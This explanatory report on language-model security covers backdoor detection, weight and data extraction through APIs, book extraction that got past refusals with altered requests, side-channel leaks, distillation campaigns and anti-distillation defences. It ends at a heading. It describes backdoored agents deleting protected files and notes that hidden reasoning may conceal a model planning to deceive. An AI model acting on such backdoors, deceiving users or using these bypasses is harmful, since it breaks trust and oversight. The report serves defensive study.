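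When backdoors are rare, even a test with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 models on a public site has a backdoor like Bulut's, and the page of weight changes works equally well on all of them. Among 100,000 models, it would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored ones and almost 2,200 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 27 would be real.

All of these comparisons require a clean base model. A company that downloads a stranger's version of Qwen can compare it with Alibaba's release, but it can't check Alibaba's own release this way, because any earlier version comes from Alibaba too. Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that avoids part of this problem. They train a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. In the Harry Potter experiment, prompts about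 the books showed the largest difference among 518 groups of prompts. The trusted model can come from another family, but the signal was much weaker when the researchers used a Llama model to check Qwen models.

### What a buyer can check

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | What else the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test prompts | Black-box | A prompt that happens to contain the trigger | Misses triggers that nobody thinks to try |
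| Look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Black-box | A list with the trigger on it and a behaviour to look for | Can't cover long phrases |
| Output comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues, Bulut) | Grey-box, with logits or token probabilities | The base model | Attacker can remove the traces on ordinary text |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Grey-box, with activations | A clean model and prompts close to the trigger | Can't locate arbitrary strings |
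| Gradient search (Hughes and colleagues) | White-box | A behaviour to look for | Finds jailbreaks instead |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | White-box | A check suited to the planted behaviour | Needs memorised poison and a fixed trigger |
| Weight comparison (Khilar, Petrowitsch and colleagues, Bulut) | White-box | The base model, and usually some clean fine-tuned versions | Attacker can disguise the weight changes |

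A customer with only API access is generally limited to the first two rows. Microsoft's scanner needs attention values, and an ordinary chat API doesn't let the customer send the opening markers without a message. The look-up needs only inputs and outputs, but repeating it with the ToxScreen list would take about 3.6 million queries and would still miss a longer trigger that wasn't on the list.

Testing a short list of likely triggers is more practical. The list should include the customer's name, for example in file paths like those that triggered Hu and colleagues' agents. Their largest agent reacted so often that even a modest test on the customer's own tasks would probably have exposed the backdoor. The customer can also rerun each task with the name replaced and compare the results. These tests should use the same tools and permissions the agent will have when deployed.

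If 1,000 such tasks produce no misbehaviour, the customer can be 95% confident that the agent misbehaves on fewer than 0.3% of similar tasks. The test can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger appeared in none of them. To guard against such a backdoor, the customer can restrict what the agent can do. As Matsuoka notes, an agent without permission to change protected files can't delete them by itself, whatever its weights contain.

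## What does a model's API reveal about its weights and training data?

A customer with only API access can't see a model's weights, but every answer depends on them and so carries some information about them. A few answers are enough to calculate every weight of a very simple model. Researchers have recovered one layer and long passages of training text from large language models, and have roughly estimated the models' size.

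### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b called the bias, and turns the total into a probability p. An attacker who sees p can undo the last step by calculating the log-odds:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b

The right-hand side is linear in the unknown weights. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 suitable queries give enough equations to solve for all of them.

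Suppose a bank's model uses income and debt, both on a standardised scale, to estimate the probability of loan approval. An attacker sends the model three queries.

| Income | Debt | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.119 | −2 |

The top row gives b = −1. The middle row gives w₁ − 1 = 1, so the weight on income is 2. The bottom row gives a weight of −1 on debt. The attacker can now predict, without asking the bank, that an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1 has a 50% chance.

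Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to copy models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's machine-learning service. Copying a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The obvious countermeasure is to return only the predicted class, without a probability. With that restriction, the researchers needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

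### The last layer of a language model

A large language model is far too complicated to solve in this way, but its last step is linear. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix W to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W·h

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for instance, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

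Consider a toy model with a vocabulary of five words and a hidden state of two numbers, (a, b). Its last layer computes the logits a, b, a + b, a − b and 2a + b. Three prompts might give these results:

| Hidden state (invisible to the attacker) | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2, 0, 3 |
| (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 3, 3 |
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, 3, 3, 6 |

The bottom row of logits is the sum of the two above it. Any other prompt will also give a combination of those two rows, because only two hidden numbers can vary. Real logits contain rounding errors, so the attacker calculates singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction. Here they are about 9.8, 2.6 and 0. Two are clearly above zero, so the hidden dimension is two.

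The attacker can also use the top two rows as the columns of a substitute for W. This substitute equals W·G, where G is an unknown two-by-two matrix. The attacker can't determine G completely, because a model with the matrix W·G and hidden states altered to match would give the same logits. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that most models rescale every hidden state to the same length just before the last layer, which narrows the uncertainty to a rotation or reflection.

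Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, carried out this attack on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used this bias to push different tokens into the top five, compared them with a fixed reference token, and reconstructed the full list of logits.

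| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The layer contains a small share of a model's weights, about 2% (131 million) in LLaMA 7B and about 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer, but nobody had previously extracted precise information about the weights of a commercial language model.

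### Estimating size through a restricted API

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now reveal the log-probability of only the token the model chose, and no longer let customers bias the logits. These restrictions stop the 2024 attack, but they also remove a tool that some customers used to control a model's output. Adding random noise to the logits would have given less protection. In Khilar's toy model, noise as large as the logits distorted the recovered matrix, but the attack still recovered the hidden dimension exactly.

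Ellis and colleagues found a way to estimate the hidden dimension even under the new restrictions. They send thousands of unusual prompts repeatedly, until many of the prompts have each returned the same large set of tokens. The log-probabilities of these tokens form a matrix whose singular values indicate the dimension. On 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23% on average, and four were exact. The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens.

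Timing gives away more for less. For long prompts, the time a model needs before it starts to answer is roughly

T ≈ β·L·ℓ²·d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the hidden dimension. The researchers fitted α and β on models of known size and then solved for L, using only about 10 million tokens. From L and d they calculated the total number of parameters. For larger models, this total was off by about 65% on average when they had to estimate d as well. They ran all the models themselves, and a commercial provider's unknown hardware would probably make the timing harder to interpret.

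Other methods need only the text of the answers, so restrictions on logits don't affect them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly, because storing more facts takes more parameters. The paper calibrates its estimate on 93 open-weight models, so the estimate will be wrong for a model that stores facts much more or less efficiently than those models do. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives lower bounds on size from how well a model continues famous texts such as classic novels.

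### Recovering whole networks

Researchers can recover every layer of some small networks. Most of these attacks target networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output changes in a straight line with its input until a neuron switches on or off and the slope jumps. For example, a network with a single neuron might compute 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1). Its slopes in x₁ and x₂ are both 0 while the neuron is off, and 6 and −3 while it is on, so the neuron's two weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. An attacker finds where the slope jumps by making tiny changes to the input, uses the jumps to recover the first layer, and uses that layer to work out the next.

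In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network with 100,000 parameters from about three million queries, but their method failed beyond the third layer. In *Navigating the Deep* (2025), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues were the first to recover deeper networks from start to finish without a search that grows exponentially. Their main examples had eight layers of eight neurons each, and the copies were accurate to within 0.04% on 73% of inputs. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports recovering networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons when the attacker sees only the predicted class. The copies gave the same answer as the originals on over 98% of test inputs.

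These attacks don't work on commercial language models. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input and can read the output at 64-bit precision. Customers of a language model submit tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, and usually get back text. Transformers also contain attention and normalisation, which the attacks on ReLU networks can't handle, and are many thousands of times larger than those networks.

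Some researchers are working on the missing components. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) gives theoretical results for simplified attention models, including one for learning a single attention head with a number of queries that grows with the square of the input dimension. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (November 2026) describes an attack on one complete transformer block, but the attacker must feed vectors directly into the block and read its output vector, which no ordinary API allows.

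Better methods may not recover all the weights either, because some weights don't affect any output. In a toy network with one layer beneath the last, Khilar showed that 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in a weight matrix could change without affecting any output, because no input ever exercised them. Someone who only wants a working copy can ignore such weights. If they only need the model's abilities, they can instead train another model on its answers.

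Defences against whole-network recovery are at an early stage. Kurian and Aysu presented Train to Defend as the first such defence. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) already describes an attack on it.

### Was this text in the training data?

An attacker uses membership inference to try to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. Models tend to predict their training text better than other text, so a low loss is a clue. But almost any model has a low loss on a nursery rhyme and a high loss on a page of random numbers, so the attacker needs to know what loss to expect if the text was not in the training data.

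The strongest attacks find out by training many reference models, some with the text and some without. They then compare how well the two groups explain the loss ℓ(x) that the target model gives the text x:

Λ(x) = p( ℓ(x) | trained on x ) / p( ℓ(x) | not trained on x )

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the text was in the training data.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested membership inference on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models are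 trained on more data, with fewer passes over each text, so any single text affects the model less.

An attacker can compensate by testing many texts together. Suppose training on a document raises its score by only 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, this gives an AUC of about 0.56, which is too weak to classify one document. Averaged over 1,000 independent documents, the same difference is more than six times the standard error. A newspaper might therefore find out whether a developer used its archive, but not whether a given article was included. It would need comparable articles that the developer certainly didn't use, or it might only detect a difference in subject or date.

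Commercial APIs make these attacks harder because they don't usually return the probability of customer-supplied text, and customers can't train realistic reference models without knowing the architecture. The danger is greater for smaller private datasets. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) finds that the attacks are much more effective against data used for fine-tuning. The standard defence is differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example and adds noise during training, usually making the model somewhat less accurate.

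### Getting books back out

If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, no statistical test is needed to show that it was trained on the passage, because it could hardly have produced the text by chance. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

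They counted only matching passages of at least 100 words, allowing for small gaps. The results for the first Harry Potter book were as follows:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Altered requests needed | Cost of the continuation stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | none | $2.44 |
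| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | none | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect its refusals more than its memory. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised, but still usually recovered 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

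These models are now more than a year old, but larger models generally memorise more. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found a higher risk of extraction in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the smaller ones. It also found memorised passages that a test for exact matches would miss because the model changed a word or two.

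Developers try to prevent extraction by training models to refuse and by filtering outputs. Both measures interrupted some of the attempts by Ahmed and colleagues, who got around most of them by changing settings such as the length of each answer. They told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period. Refusals and filters also leave the memorised text in the weights, which could matter legally because a German court has ruled that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal when the study appeared.

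An outsider can use extraction to show that a text was in a model's secret training data, but failing to extract a text doesn't prove that it was left out. The developer can prevent extraction by improving the model's refusals, without changing the training data.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

An eavesdropper on the network can learn things that the API doesn't reveal to its customers. Encryption hides a message's content but not its size, because the encrypted message is the original size plus a constant. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so the sizes of the encrypted packets can reveal the lengths of the tokens. In 2024, Weiss and others used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Several providers responded by adding random padding or sending tokens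 in groups, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that this has made that attack ineffective.

An attack that only tries to recognise whether a conversation is about a chosen topic is harder to stop. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the packets. The best classifier scored above 98% for 17 of the models, on a scale where 100% is perfect.

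McDonald and Bar Or then projected the results to a network where only one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could catch 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms. This projection is uncertain because it rests on only about 2,300 test questions. For several models, precision falls straight from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half the targets, a drop that a single false alarm in the test would produce. Even a test with no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.13%. At that rate, 13 innocent people would be flagged for every 10,000 conversations, compared with at most one real target. They also advise a conservative reading.

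They measured three countermeasures on GPT-4o-mini, which resisted them more than other models did:

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injecting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The reductions look small, but they were measured on a dataset in which almost half the conversations were about money laundering. When targets are rare, a slightly worse classifier produces many more false alarms. For one model with a score of 93.4%, an eavesdropper trying to catch a tenth of the targets would achieve a precision of only 2.3%. This helps to explain why Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, describes the remaining risk on Azure as no longer practical. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, while some other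 providers declined or did not reply. Users can protect themselves by using a VPN or turning off streaming.

Techniques that make models faster create further leaks. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects them, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer identified which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was over 75% for each of four speculative decoding methods. With more random sampling, it fell to 24% for one of them, still above the 2% expected from guessing. Padding packets and grouping tokens also reduce this leak.

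Prompt caching saves time by keeping the model's intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt. If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and see whether the answer starts unusually fast. In autumn 2024, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of these shared the cache among all customers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers now separate caches by account or organisation, and investigates whether gateway services undo this by sending many customers' prompts through one account. *Mirage* (2026) proposes delaying the answers to suspicious requests until they look like uncached ones. The defence has to wait nearly as long as the slowest uncached answers take, because if it matched only the average delay, the slowest answers would still differ.

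## Can a competitor copy a model by questioning it?

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without recovering its weights. It can send the model many prompts, collect the answers and train its own model on them. In this process, called distillation, the original model is the teacher and the competitor's model is the student.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In the simplest version, the student learns to predict the teacher's answers token by token, just as it would learn from any other text. For a prompt x and an answer y, the loss is

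L = −Σ log S(y_t | x, y_<t)

where S is the probability that the student gives each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Averaged over many answers from the teacher, this equals

H(T) + KL(T ‖ S)

H(T) measures how much the teacher's answers vary, which the student can't change. KL(T ‖ S) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when the two agree. Training therefore pushes the student towards the teacher's behaviour on the chosen prompts. The formula doesn't include the teacher's weights, so the student can have a different size and architecture.

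Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that OpenAI also offers business customers tools for distilling its models. The controversy is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

Early results suggested that a model trained on another model's answers mostly copied its style without matching its accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover. The researchers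 concluded that improving the base model would help more than imitation.

Reasoning models changed this because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. A student trained on these chains can learn how to work through a problem, rather than seeing only the result. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's reasoning. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same base model reached 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

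Developers can also use the teacher without training the student to imitate it. CNAS describes developers using a stronger model to write new tasks, remove errors from training data or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. When the teacher grades, the student learns from its own attempts, so it isn't limited to the teacher's solutions.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get access anyway and generate over 16 million exchanges.

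| Company | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

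Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says the metadata pointed to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's traffic fitted its public product plans, and Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

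Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders have to trust a competitor's account. OpenAI made a similar accusation to a House committee, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used disguised third-party routes to get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

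### The joint advisory

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

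The advisory makes specific allegations, such as that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But the agencies infer the "core" claim from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which suggest that the companies value distillation but don't show how good their models would have been without it.

Some of the dates don't fit either. The agencies list models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Most of the other models on the list also appeared after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, so they could only have contributed to later updates. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, saying it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but that figure comes from the original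 V3 report of December 2024, before most of the listed models came out.

The White House had already accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. The official who made the accusation did not explain how the government knew, and Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment before publication (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry defended distillation as common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Its statement did not address the alleged fake accounts. In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance,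 but said she had not read the reports.

### How much does distillation explain?

No public estimate separates the effect of distillation from everything else the Chinese companies did, and the available estimates cover only how much text they collected. CNAS cites Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted text would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude".

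A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as much, so CNAS overstates the difference. Of the three companies, DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's implied rate of roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it collected 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than its own fine-tuning dataset for R1. It may have taken more from other developers or without being caught, but the Claude exchanges alone are weak evidence that DeepSeek depended on distillation. The case against MiniMax is stronger because it accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges.

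The actual benefit is hard to measure, according to CNAS, because a researcher would need to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. That could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and would require data that the companies keep secret. Benchmarks don't resolve the question. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which could be because their developers distilled the skills that are easiest to extract or because they concentrated on the most useful skills.

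CNAS therefore relies partly on the argument that companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't spend so much effort on something that didn't work. This is plausible, but it only shows that the companies expect some benefit. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that a teacher model's outputs don't always improve a student model and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. If Anthropic is right that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, that weakens the doubt about reinforcement learning.

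In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours government action but acknowledges that the public record doesn't yet show how much any particular company relies on distillation. In an April memo, the White House conceded that copied models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

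### Finding the accounts

Limits on individual accounts do little to stop these campaigns. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of using 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks. That averages about 27 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer working with an agent could easily exceed.

Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. The three agencies also advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits.

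Distillers try to hide these patterns by buying access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. However, CNAS points out that resellers can't hide the prompts, because the model has to process them to answer.

Honest testers can look much like distillers. A red team may open a new account and send thousands of similar prompts about one ability as fast as the API allows. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters most often exploited these routes. Independent researchers are likely to need them too.

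### Hiding the reasoning

Many American developers hide their models' reasoning or show customers only a summary. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic has measured how much summaries hinder copying. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, compared with 71.8% when trained on summarised reasoning. That difference of 43 problems is unlikely to be chance. A competitor who gets only summaries can still end up with a capable student, but how much the summaries contributed depends on how good the student was beforehand.

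Distillers also try to trick models into revealing the hidden reasoning. In October 2026, Anthropic described several defences against this:

- New API accounts can no longer edit the conversation around a record of Claude's reasoning. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction covers all API accounts.
- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%.
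- Accounts that keep trying face stricter usage limits, and Anthropic charges for the requests it blocks.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This is the best available evidence that any defence works, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Distillers may also have moved to less protected models, as Anthropic expects them to unless other developers adopt similar defences. The company says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

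These measures also make testing harder. A safety researcher might want to keep an agent's reasoning fixed, change one earlier message and see whether the agent still takes a harmful action. Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that editing earlier context has legitimate uses and offers adjustments for them. Summaries may also leave out the one sentence that shows the model has recognised a test or is planning to deceive the user.

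The low false-positive rate is only partly reassuring. If it is an average over ordinary traffic, the rate for a red team that deliberately sends unusual requests may be much higher, and the team would have to pay for each request that Anthropic wrongly blocks.

### Altering and marking the answers

The three agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. This amounts to data poisoning by the defender. The agencies acknowledge that distillers already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. An honest tester who comes under suspicion might not notice the changes and could publish results about a degraded version of the model.

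A watermark leaves the quality of the answers almost unchanged and helps to prove copying afterwards. In a common design, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary as "green" before each token, and the teacher slightly favours green tokens. A student trained on its answers picks up a weaker form of the same preference. If a share g of the student's N tokens is green, the strength of the evidence is

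z = (g − 0.5)·√N / 0.5

With 51% green tokens in a sample of 100,000, z is about 6.3. If the tokens are independent, chance would produce a value this high less than once in a billion samples. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues detected such traces in open-weight students even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But a distiller can remove the trace by paraphrasing the answers before training, as Leyi Pan and colleagues found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025).

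A developer can also plant a fingerprint, a distinctive answer to an unusual question, and check whether a suspected copy repeats it. This works only if the distiller happened to collect that answer. Neither watermarks nor fingerprints prevent distillation, but a test for either that outsiders could repeat would be better public evidence than logs only the developer can see.

### Shared intelligence and new laws

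If a distiller divides its requests among several companies, each sees only part of the campaign. Cloud providers that resell access to a model may also have promised customers not to share their prompts with the model's developer. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes that would let companies recognise matching suspicious prompts without revealing the text. Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited such cooperation, and calls for official guidance confirming that narrow exchanges of security information are legal.

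One of several bills Congress is considering would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers.

As introduced, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the U.S. government to identify foreign attackers, publish a list of them and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. It would also let the president freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026. As of October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List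 over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

The bill defines an attack as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The person must also get around access controls, use false credentials or break terms that forbid such use. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, their focus on particular abilities or the use of several coordinated accounts. A red team that trains no model could therefore come under suspicion if it gets around an access control during a test.

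The bill also covers people from countries that aren't hostile, because its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack. Suppose a British researcher trains a small model on Claude's answers to study how models pass on unwanted traits. If Anthropic's terms forbid this and the company hasn't given permission, she would meet the definition, and the State Department could publish her name on the list of attackers.

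## What can an attacker achieve with inputs alone?

Copying a model takes a huge number of queries, but causing a wrong answer or a forbidden action may take just one. Researchers first studied these inference-time attacks in depth on image classifiers, where the math is easiest to follow.

### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy explained why such inputs exist in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), starting from a linear model. A linear classifier multiplies each input value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker may change every value by at most ε. The most effective choice is to raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, so that every change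 pushes the score the same way:

change in score = Σ w_i · ε · sign(w_i) = ε · Σ |w_i|

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. If the values run from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, which is too small to notice. If a linear classifier's weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, changing every pixel value by one step in the direction that raises the score will raise it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of a class, that increase takes the classifier's confidence in the class from 5% to 95%.

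Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, noise typically moves the score by about √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the deliberate change does. A classifier can therefore do well on thousands of noisy photographs and still misclassify one with a deliberate change no larger than the noise.

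Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real image classifiers, though not linear, are close enough to linear over short distances for the same method to work, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. In their best-known example, a classifier labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after an invisible change to the image.

Linearity may not be the whole explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers also rely on informative patterns that people don't notice. They altered images until a model mistook them for other classes, then relabelled them to match the mistakes. A new model trained only on these apparently mislabelled images still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained real information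 about the classes.

### Attacking without the weights

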